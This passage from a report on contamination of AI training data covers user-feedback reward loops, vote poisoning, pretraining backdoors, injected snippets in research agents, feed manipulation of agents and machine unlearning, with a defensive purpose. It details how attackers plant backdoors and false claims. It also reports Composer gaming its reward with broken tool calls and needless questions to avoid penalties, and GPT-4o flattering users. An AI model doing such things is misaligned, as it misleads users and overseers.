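Because of these biases and version 12's failure, Nie and colleagues no longer consider user-signal models suitable as a direct reward. They use two, one for continued conversation and one for thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies. For each message taken from user traffic, Meta picks the most suitable of several models and has it write multiple replies. Reward models score the replies, and the best one goes into the training data if its score is high enough. However, the main reward throughout the project came from the preferences of trained annotators, so version 12's failure is not clean evidence against using user reactions as a reward.

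Ranking limits how far user reactions can change the model, because it only selects from replies that existing models have written. Repeated training steps weaken this limit. Han and colleagues also trained their chatbot on the best of four candidate replies, and after thousands of such steps it still said goodbye too often. Meta's character team gives user reactions a smaller role and rebuilds its set of ranked replies for each version of its model.

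A chatbot can also pick up a habit from logged conversations without being rewarded for it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis in the chatbot's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the logged conversations it trained on. In a live feedback loop, many of those messages come from an earlier version of the chatbot. Meta now cleans the conversations as well as checking the reward.

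### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor uses live reactions much more directly in training Composer, its coding model. Before each release, it runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it only if it finds no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues report that an A/B test of Composer 1.5 showed these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
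| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The company reported these results itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also probably close to what the reward encourages. An edit can stay in the code because it works or because nobody has noticed its flaws.

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, which are instructions to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, which is ordinary data cleaning. Invalid calls therefore never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

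Under Tab's simplified rewards, an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns −0.15 on average, while a discarded example has no effect on training, much like a reward of 0. Cursor deliberately gave silence a reward of 0 for Tab, but Composer's data-cleaning rule accidentally gave the model a similar way to avoid the expected penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which at −0.25 each would again be worse than a real attempt.

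Composer's other way to avoid a penalty for risky code was to ask the user to clarify the request, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged needless ones, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward.

A model can improve a measure like the first one in the table by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose it makes 80 easy edits, of which 90% stay in the code, and 20 hard ones, of which 40% stay, so that 80% stay overall. If the model asks a question instead of attempting each hard edit, the figure rises to 90%, but users end up with eight fewer lasting edits. The number of edits therefore matters as much as the share that stay. There is no evidence that Cursor's gain came from avoiding hard edits.

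Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but also easier to catch, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. They treat each hack as a bug report for the training system. This argument is strongest when users can see the failure. A programmer may soon notice that Composer keeps asking questions, but a person who receives flattering advice may be pleased with it for weeks.

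### Which checks found the faults

The fault usually raised the score that the company was watching, so a different kind of check had to find it.

| Fault | What looked good | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot says goodbye too often | Rate of hearts | Researchers reading replies |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Offline tests and A/B test | Testers' impressions, then complaints and monitoring after release |
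| Version 12 overfits to the reward model | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal prompts, then the A/B test |
| Composer makes broken tool calls | Absence of penalties | Cursor does not say |
| Composer asks needless questions | Reward for edits | Monitoring of how often it edits |

The A/B test caught version 12 because it measured people's actual use, while the model had trained on predicted preferences. OpenAI's A/B test missed sycophancy because people liked the flattery at first. An A/B test is therefore good for checking whether a reward model predicts behaviour correctly, but not whether that behaviour is good for users.

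Live learning still has advantages. It lets Cursor learn from real programmers, whom it can't simulate as accurately as their computers. At Meta, when Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of earlier versions' traffic, engagement depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher. But higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since GPT-4o's sycophantic update also brought people back more often. The case for live learning is stronger in programming, where failing code can show that a user's first approval was mistaken, than in personal advice, where the consequences may never appear in the log.

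Fast cycles also leave less time for checking. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's spans about 33 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so no version could stay in service long enough to complete one. If each version made 0.5% fewer edits than the last, each change might be dismissed as insignificant, but the total would fall by about 15% in a week. Rubinstein and colleagues' boiling frog attack exploited the same weakness in a traffic detector. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make this drift easier to see.

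## 2025–2026: Harmful ratings, web pages and posts that reach language models

Honest ratings can pull a model towards flattery, as they may have done with GPT-4o. A hostile user can use the same rating buttons to promote a particular falsehood. A vote can only approve or disapprove of something the model has already written, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around that limit in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT and IBM.

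### Planting a claim by voting

To get the model to write the false claim, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true answer and a false one. The attacker then votes for the answer if it is false and against it if it is true, so either result helps the attack. When the company later trains the model on users' votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, even when someone asks about the subject without the attacker's instructions.

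The random choice matters because of how this kind of training works. Both training methods in the study use the quantity

r = ln(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply),

and an upvote rewards the model for raising r. If the model already gave the false reply 99% of the time, r could rise by at most 0.01, and the model would learn almost nothing. At 50%, r can rise by 0.69. A reply that the model gives 0.1% of the time has far more room to rise, but the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to see it once. An even choice is a good compromise. In trials of the method, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

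In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The researchers then tested the model with two-choice and open-ended questions.

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen, two-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
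|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The insecure code switched off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. The code still runs, so its user may notice nothing. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of the experiments.

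The two-choice figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that picks at random scores 50%. A score of 53% means that the model had no real preference for secure code, not that it had firmly adopted the insecure habit. The 65% for the invented animal came from a version of the attack that added the plain question to the prompt. Without that addition, the figure was 51%.

False facts hardly affected open-ended answers, which are what most chatbot users see. The model kept its original answers after training on up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them came from the attacker. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer one of its existing habits than accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The training method can teach new facts, however.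 When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, as an insider could, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers.

The results also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the model chose the false option in 11% of two-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to those in the main experiments, but they are much weaker.

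### From 2,000 ratings to a commercial service

In the main experiments, one person supplied a tenth of all the ratings, which is unrealistic for a popular chatbot. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share. In the test with financial news, 100 malicious ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when those ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the attack can work when malicious ratings make up about 1% of the total, but a service that collects millions of votes between updates would dilute the same 100 ratings far more.

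A commercial pipeline may also use votes less directly. At Meta, predicted heart reactions were only one part of the reward, so a false claim would have had to raise the combined score. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate any safeguards commercial systems may have. Their study shows a weakness in a training method, but it is not evidence that anyone has used that weakness to change a commercial chatbot.

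The researchers call for stronger defences but do not test any in their main experiments. One defence is to limit how many votes from each account enter the training data. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 votes must run 40 accounts, which is easy where accounts are free. The company could also limit the total influence of votes on one narrow subject, whoever cast them. Two hundred votes about an animal nobody else mentions should stand out. Removing exact duplicates would not be enough, because the attack worked about as well when they varied the wording.

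The company can also check the rated text. In this attack, the prompt contains the false answer, so software could discard votes on replies that mostly repeat the prompt. (Tay's "repeat after me" command also let users dictate replies.) This would also discard votes from people who ask a chatbot to correct their spelling, but that loss seems small. The company could also ask the current model the question without the false answer, and set aside any upvoted reply that contradicts the model's answer. But this would also set aside genuine corrections, which are among the most useful feedback a company gets. A security scanner could reject the insecure code. False news about yesterday's stock market is harder to catch, because the model has no information about that day to check it against.

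### A backdoor from 250 documents

User votes usually enter late in a language model's training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need to add to that collection in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

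The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed a common rule for using computing power efficiently, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained separate models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

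Each malicious document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training in large and small models, after training on similar numbers of malicious documents.

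Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. If 250 documents are enough, a larger training set doesn't protect a model by itself, and it gives the attacker more places to publish.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how companies train on product logs. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of malicious examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

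### Why the number stayed constant, and where it may not

In Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector, the attacker's share of the traffic limited the damage, because every genuine point pulled the average back. Clean data probably does much less to counter a backdoor, because hardly any genuine document contains the trigger, so the model learns almost nothing from clean data about what should follow it. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary ratings mostly push the model in unrelated directions and so fail to cancel malicious votes. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may partly offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean data.

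If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs should not stay constant when clean data contradicts the attack. Someone who wants a model to give the wrong capital of France has to compete with many correct pages. Even 2,000 votes for false facts failed to change open-ended answers, which is consistent with this. A logging fault also differs from a backdoor in this way, because clean records containing the same input continue to correct the model.

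There are other reasons not to treat 250 as the price of poisoning any model:

- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are larger and train on far more text per parameter.
- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues do not know whether a complex one, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, would need more documents.
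- The researchers put the documents directly into the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's filters, and long runs of random tokens are easy to recognize.
- The pretrained models did not go through the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so nobody knows whether the backdoor would have survived it.

Further training on clean data did weaken a backdoor in another experiment. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of malicious examples, although it needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches. At least 1,700 further steps of clean training then slowly reduced the success rate. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at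 different speeds depending on how the malicious examples had been spaced, so a company can't assume that a set amount of clean training will remove one.

Filtering is harder when an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data. Suppose that 100 malicious documents are harmless and 250 are enough, as in the gibberish experiment. If an attacker publishes 250, a filter has to catch 60% of them to leave only 100. If the attacker publishes 2,500, it has to catch 96%. Attackers could also plausibly get access to the data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

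### Sixteen hours of Grok

Harmful text can also reach a language model as operational data. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

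According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when a change to code that runs before the model accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's input. These included instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human in an engaging way, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". As a result, Grok treated hate speech in a thread as something to imitate. xAI says it identified the responsible lines through experiments, including ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes.

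Extremist posts were already on X before the update, which changed how Grok used them. Comparing the day's incoming posts with the previous day's would probably have revealed nothing unusual. Running the same set of hostile threads through the old and new code would have been much more likely to reveal the fault.

xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The faulty code was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so Grok went on posting for at least three hours after the investigation began. xAI then disabled the bot, removed the outdated instructions and restructured the system. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that the company was also deleting posts and had begun to block hate speech before Grok published it.

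xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If so, the contamination was in Grok's operational data and instructions, and removing the instructions was enough to fix later replies. On the day, Grok's own account had instead attributed the problem to "an earlier model iteration", PolitiFact reports. A chatbot's explanation of its own faults is poor evidence, and xAI's later statement is much more specific, but it did not include the results of the company's experiments. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which the instruction to match other people's tone does not easily explain.

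### Thirteen words in a research report

Grok read whatever thread a user brought to it, but a research agent finds its own sources by breaking the user's question into several web searches. It then reads the results and writes a report with citations. An attacker who wants to target the agent can't know in advance what it will search for.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these agents' searches often lead to the same few pages. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open research systems. Between 17% and 23% of the returned pages were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. For each system, at least one such page came up repeatedly in 10 or all 11 of the topics. One video appeared for 11 questions comparing products.

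The researchers chose the most frequent of these pages for each topic and system. When the search engine returned that page, and only then, their software intercepted the results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service to the short snippet that the agent receives. They did not edit the real web.

| System | Search returned the edited page | Report named the invented product | Share of exposed reports that named it |
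|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

OmniThink was the most resistant, probably because it keeps only the passages most relevant to each part of its report. Giving the agents whole Reddit threads diluted the planted text but did not stop the attack. With about 130 planted words at the end of each of three threads, 30% to 53% of exposed reports still named the product.

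Some subjects were harder to attack than others. Between 45% and 100% of exposed reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the system, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. The search engine rarely returned the same user-written page twice for questions about weight-loss supplements, so the attacker had almost nothing to edit.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 varied questions about supplements on Co-STORM. The edited text reached the agent in 99 cases, and 46 reports (10% of the total) mentioned a compound that does not exist.

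These figures assume that the planted text stays online long enough for a search engine to index it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how quickly moderators would remove it. All three systems also wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, and a stronger one might be less likely to rely on the planted text. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false information on the real web. They did find that user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. Google's product therefore appears more exposed, although a system can read pages it doesn't cite.

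### Defences for research agents

Zhang and colleagues examined four defences, though for one of them they estimated only the cost.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore eight sites with user-written content | Pages found per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and report quality from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 |
| Discard text that a language model finds unusual | Would discard genuine posts first, because the planted text was more fluent |
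| Look for reports that differ from a clean version | Similarity to the clean version was 0.86 to 0.89, against 0.72 to 0.80 between clean reports on the same topic |
| Have a language model check each user-written snippet | 7% to 11% more calls to the model, with no measurement of accuracy |

Ignoring the eight sites completely blocks attacks through them, though an attacker could still use other sites that accept public contributions. The researchers say that ignoring the sites makes reports worse, but the measured loss is tiny. They point out that their quality score reflects how well the model writes more than how useful its sources are. A reader who wants to know how hard it is to cancel a contract may need other customers' stories, but losing anonymous comments seems to matter much less for a question about the safety of a supplement.

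Fluency filters failed because they flag garbled text, which some older attacks produced. Here, a language model wrote the planted sentences, and they read more smoothly than ordinary Reddit comments. A reversed filter, which treats smooth text as suspicious, would rate a planted snippet as more suspicious than a genuine one only 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison of finished reports is a weaker test than it looks because the similarity range of 0.72 to 0.80 comes from pairs of clean reports that answered different questions. Two reports on the same question were, unsurprisingly, more alike. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, adding one recommendation changes little of a report, and an operator would not normally have a clean version for comparison.

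A more direct check would require a second, independent source before the agent recommends any product. An invented compound that appears in only one comment would fail this check. But the attacker could edit several pages, and the agent would then have to recognize that they were not independent.

### Feeds that follow an agent's likes

Some people now let AI agents manage their social media accounts. A recommendation system chooses what the agent reads, and the agent's reactions influence what it reads next. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) studies how an attacker could use this loop to fill an agent's feed with planted posts.

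Their simulated platform gives each post the score

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts).

The attacker plants a series of posts in stages. The first stage closely matches the user's profile, and each later stage matches it a little less while still resembling the stage before. Suppose an ordinary post has a profile similarity of 0.80 and a late-stage planted post has 0.70. With no likes on record, the ordinary post ranks higher. But if the agent has liked several earlier planted posts, with a similarity of 0.95 to the late-stage post and 0.60 to the ordinary one, the late-stage post ranks higher, scoring 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 against 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28. The attacker publishes all the posts at the start, and the agent's likes at each stage raise the ranking of the next.

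Xing and colleagues tested this with 50 user profiles, six language models and 2,000 ordinary posts. They planted 200 posts for each user and ran 400 rounds, showing the agent ten posts in each. On average, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Because of the agent's likes, between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed despite being too dissimilar to the profile to qualify otherwise.

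There is a limit to how far the posts can drift. If s is the profile similarity of the weakest ordinary post that still qualifies for the feed, Xing and colleagues' simplified analysis gives a minimum for planted posts of

s / (2 − s²).

For s = 0.80 the minimum is 0.59, and for s = 0.95 it is 0.87. A large platform probably has many more posts that closely match each user, which would raise s and leave the attacker less room. The simulation left out the age and popularity of posts, which real platforms may use. The planted posts were only lightly edited versions of ordinary ones, so the study measured what the agents saw and liked, not whether they then did anything harmful.

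The researchers did not test a defence as such, but giving past likes less weight in the score delayed the later stages. When agents could remember their recent likes, telling them to prefer something new delayed the planted posts and substantially reduced the number that got through, while telling them to prefer similar posts had the opposite effect. A platform that gives likes less weight would also be slower to learn what its honest users enjoy.

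### What remains after the source is gone

Deleting a false comment normally keeps it out of later research reports, but the agent may already have copied it. Co-STORM stores its findings while it works on a question, and planted text that it cites once can stay in the store until it writes the report. Deleting the Reddit comment halfway through would not protect that report, though the next question would start with an empty store.

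Data in other kinds of storage lasts longer. Xing and colleagues also ran their attack on OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and cleared its session after every round. Planted posts still filled much of its feed because the platform, not the agent, stored the record of likes. Clearing an agent's memory is not enough if another system keeps a record of what the agent did. In their simulation, only the five most recent likes count, so five likes for unrelated posts would remove the influence of the earlier ones. A long-term memory has no such limit, so an agent's note about an invented supplement could outlast the comment by months.

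The contamination becomes hardest to remove if the company trains on its logged answers. Suppose a research agent answers 10,000 questions about supplements in a week and, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, 10% of the reports mention the invented compound. The log then contains 1,000 well-written reports that recommend it, and satisfied users may have rated some of them highly. Deleting the planted comment that caused them would leave all 1,000 in the log. That single comment would have produced more bad training examples than the 200 ratings or 250 documents in the other experiments, though the numbers are not directly comparable because the attacks had different aims. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on such reports would keep recommending the compound.

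The same applies to Grok's posts of 8 July. The faulty instructions are gone, but any of the posts that were not deleted could become training data if xAI or another company trains a model on public posts from X.

A company can find affected answers later only if it recorded which pages the agent read for each one. A report's citations are not enough, because a page can influence a report that does not cite it.

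## 2021–2026: Removing bad data after training, and what rules require

Rolling back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, leaves the logged data unchanged, so the next retraining can bring a fault back. A full repair also has to deal with the bad records and everything the company has built from them.

### A recovery, step by step

Take the earlier example of an experiment that corrupts every record from one country, which supplies 5% of traffic, for ten days. The model retrains from scratch each night on the last 30 days. Suppose someone notices the fault at the end of day 20, when 20 nightly models have already trained on bad records. A complete recovery would go roughly like this:

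1. Stop the automatic retraining.
2. Restore the last model from before the experiment. It is 20 days out of date but never saw the fault. If another team has since changed one of its inputs, the engineers need the old version of that input too.
3. Find the affected records by experiment identifier and time. The period runs from when the first server received the new code to when the last one dropped it, which may not match the dates in the experiment's plan.
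4. Quarantine those records in storage that no training job reads. Deleting them would destroy evidence of what went wrong, and the first search may have caught too much.
5. Trace everything computed from them. This includes test sets, averages such as LEAP's snapshot of past speeds, other teams' datasets, and any model that started from a contaminated model's parameters.
6. Retrain on the remaining records.
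7. Test the new model on the affected country, using clean records it has not trained on, and compare it there with the restored model. Restart the automatic retraining only if it passes.

To retrain the models, the engineers have to judge which records are clean. After the quarantine, the window holds 20 days of data from the affected country and 30 from everywhere else. Ten of those 20 days came after the experiment, when people were responding to models that made inaccurate predictions about them. Leaving out those days as well would cut the country's data to ten days. The engineers could fill the gap with older records if tastes have not changed much.

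### What fails without data lineage

If the log contains no experiment identifiers, the engineers may know only the dates of the fault. In this example they could still filter by country. But if the experiment had drawn its 5% of users at random, they would have to discard everyone's records from those ten days. They would lose a third of the window to remove the 1.7% that is bad, or 19 good records for each bad one. If they don't know the dates either, they have to guess when the data was last clean.

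The log also can't show where the records went. A fraud team that copied the marketing team's scores without telling anyone will keep training on them after marketing has cleaned its own data. Without a list of the datasets used to train each model, the engineers can't tell which older model is safe to restore.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and other agencies, recommends logging the path that data follows through an AI system and keeping a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, in which each lasting change to a record becomes a new entry. It also advises companies to abort a training run and audit the data if the database fails its certificate check before the run.

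The signatures protect against tampering after collection. They would not have stopped the Google outage in which an input was stuck at −1, because the system itself wrote the wrong value. The record of which code and experiment produced the data is more useful for an accident like that.

### Retraining only part of a model

A company that retrains a small model every night can easily do one more full run to remove bad data. For large models, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that requires less retraining. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

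The program also trains on each shard in slices, saving the model's parameters before it adds a new slice. Retraining can then start from the last state saved before the unwanted record was added. The saved states are needed because no efficient calculation reverses a single record's effect on a neural network. A company that keeps adjusting one model, as Cursor does with Composer, has no clean version to return to unless it saved one.

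Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, it handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on pictures of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

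Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who ask a company to erase their personal data, and chose not to address poisoning. A faulty experiment usually affects far more records than a deletion request does. If the company assigns records to 20 shards at random, eight bad records will fall in about seven shards on average, but 100 will fall in nearly all of them. They found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards.

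The company can retrain fewer models if it knows in advance which records it may have to remove. Bourtoule and colleagues group records that people are likely to want deleted, and a company could similarly put all records from current experiments in one shard. If an experiment is faulty, the company discards or retrains that shard's model and keeps the other 19. But those 19 models learn nothing from the experiments, including the successful ones.

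### Adjusting a trained model to forget

Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining by adjusting the finished model. In one common method, gradient ascent, the program reverses the usual direction of training:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (gradient of the error on the bad records).

Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to reduce the error, so adding it makes the model worse at reproducing the bad records, and α sets the size of each step. Too many steps ruin the model, so *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which applies the method to a text-summarising model, allows at most 50. Every ten steps, the program tests the model on 500 clean examples and goes back to the previous saved version if quality has dropped below 95% of the original. This rule protects the good summaries but does not measure whether the poison is gone.

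Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. The researchers used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, an early language model, trained to judge film reviews. They tried three kinds of poisoning:

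- Indiscriminate poisoning made small changes to between 750 and 1,250 of the 50,000 training pictures to lower the classifier's overall accuracy.
- Targeted poisoning changed pictures so that the classifier would get chosen test pictures wrong. For GPT-2, the researchers took up to 355 reviews containing the word "Disney" and replaced the correct judgement with that word, so that the model would give it as its answer for other reviews mentioning Disney.
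- Gaussian poisoning added random noise that barely affected accuracy. The researchers kept a copy of the noise and checked whether the model's gradients were still correlated with it after unlearning. Any correlation meant that the poisoned records were still influencing the model.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy under indiscriminate poisoning after ten passes through the data, for six of the seven methods.

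| Treatment | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Keep training on the clean records | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB (trains a copy to agree with the old model only on clean records) | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Adjust only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset and retrain the last layers | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, with or without training on clean records | 10% | 10% | 10% |
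| Retrain from scratch on clean records | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. Continued training on clean records repaired most of the damage, but retraining from scratch did better with the same amount of computing. Retraining reached 88.2% after four passes, higher than any unlearning method reached after ten.

The other attacks were harder to remove. No method fully removed the targeted poison from either model. Gradient ascent had some success with the image classifier but lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over ten points. A method that adds noise during further training did best at removing the Gaussian traces from the image classifier, but it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about ten points. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records move a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, so a few corrective steps can't reverse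 the change.

These are small models, and a logging fault may be easier to unlearn than records an attacker has designed. Still, the comparison with retraining is a good reason not to rely on unlearning when retraining is affordable. *Position* (2026) also says that existing methods often fail to remove poisoning, but it cites the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

### When the company finds only some of the bad data

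Retraining works only if the company has found the bad records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can put the backdoor into the new model too, and a few hundred malicious documents may be enough.

Methods that correct the trained model can in principle remove a behaviour even when some of its causes are still unknown, but many do this badly. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the company has identified less than 80% of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster's method, designed for this situation, had an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

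*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) describes a method that adds extra parameters to a model, trains the corrupted behaviour into them, and then removes them. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor trigger, with only half the poisoned pictures identified. Before unlearning, the model gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted pictures. Afterwards it did so for about 10%, no more than chance.

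In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) present a method for correcting a model when its training data is no longer available. They train the faulty model a little more on a small substitute set with the same kind of corruption, measure how its parameters change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the original model. They report that this nearly eliminates backdoors with little harm to accuracy, and that it recovers much, but not all, of the accuracy lost to random label errors.

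This approach may suit accidents well, because engineers who have found a bug can usually reproduce it. A team that knows an input was stuck at −1 could create records with the same fault and subtract their effect. But the team would first have to know what went wrong, and success against a known trigger in a laboratory is little evidence that the approach would work against a trigger nobody has found.

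Removing data can also cause harm. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds poisoned records together with others that hide their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the company to delete the records hiding the poison. The poison then takes effect in the new model, even if the company has carried out the deletion perfectly. A company that honours deletion requests therefore needs to test the new model after each deletion, as it would after adding data.

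### Official advice

The NSA wrote the guidance with co-authors including the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

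Much of the advice applies directly to live learning. It recommends verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, protecting that feedback as carefully as other training data, and cleaning the data before every process that adjusts parameters. Under this advice, a company would check thumbs-up ratings before training on them, and Cursor would repeat its checks in every five-hour cycle.

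The NSA guidance is less convincing on how to tell an attack from data drift, the ordinary change in inputs over time. It associates slow changes with drift and abrupt ones with attacks, but the boiling frog attack on traffic detectors was deliberately slow, and a software bug can change an input overnight. The guidance's own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of whether an attacker caused it.

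It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published later in 2025, cast doubt on this for backdoors, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one at every model size they tested.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is a reference work and imposes no duties. It gives companies a common vocabulary for describing an attacker's aims and access, which helps them decide what to test. Because it defines poisoning as adversarial, a faulty experiment does not count as poisoning. The NSA guidance covers non-adversarial problems more fully, including unintentional errors and duplicated records.

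### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties concerning feedback loops and poisoning, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning.

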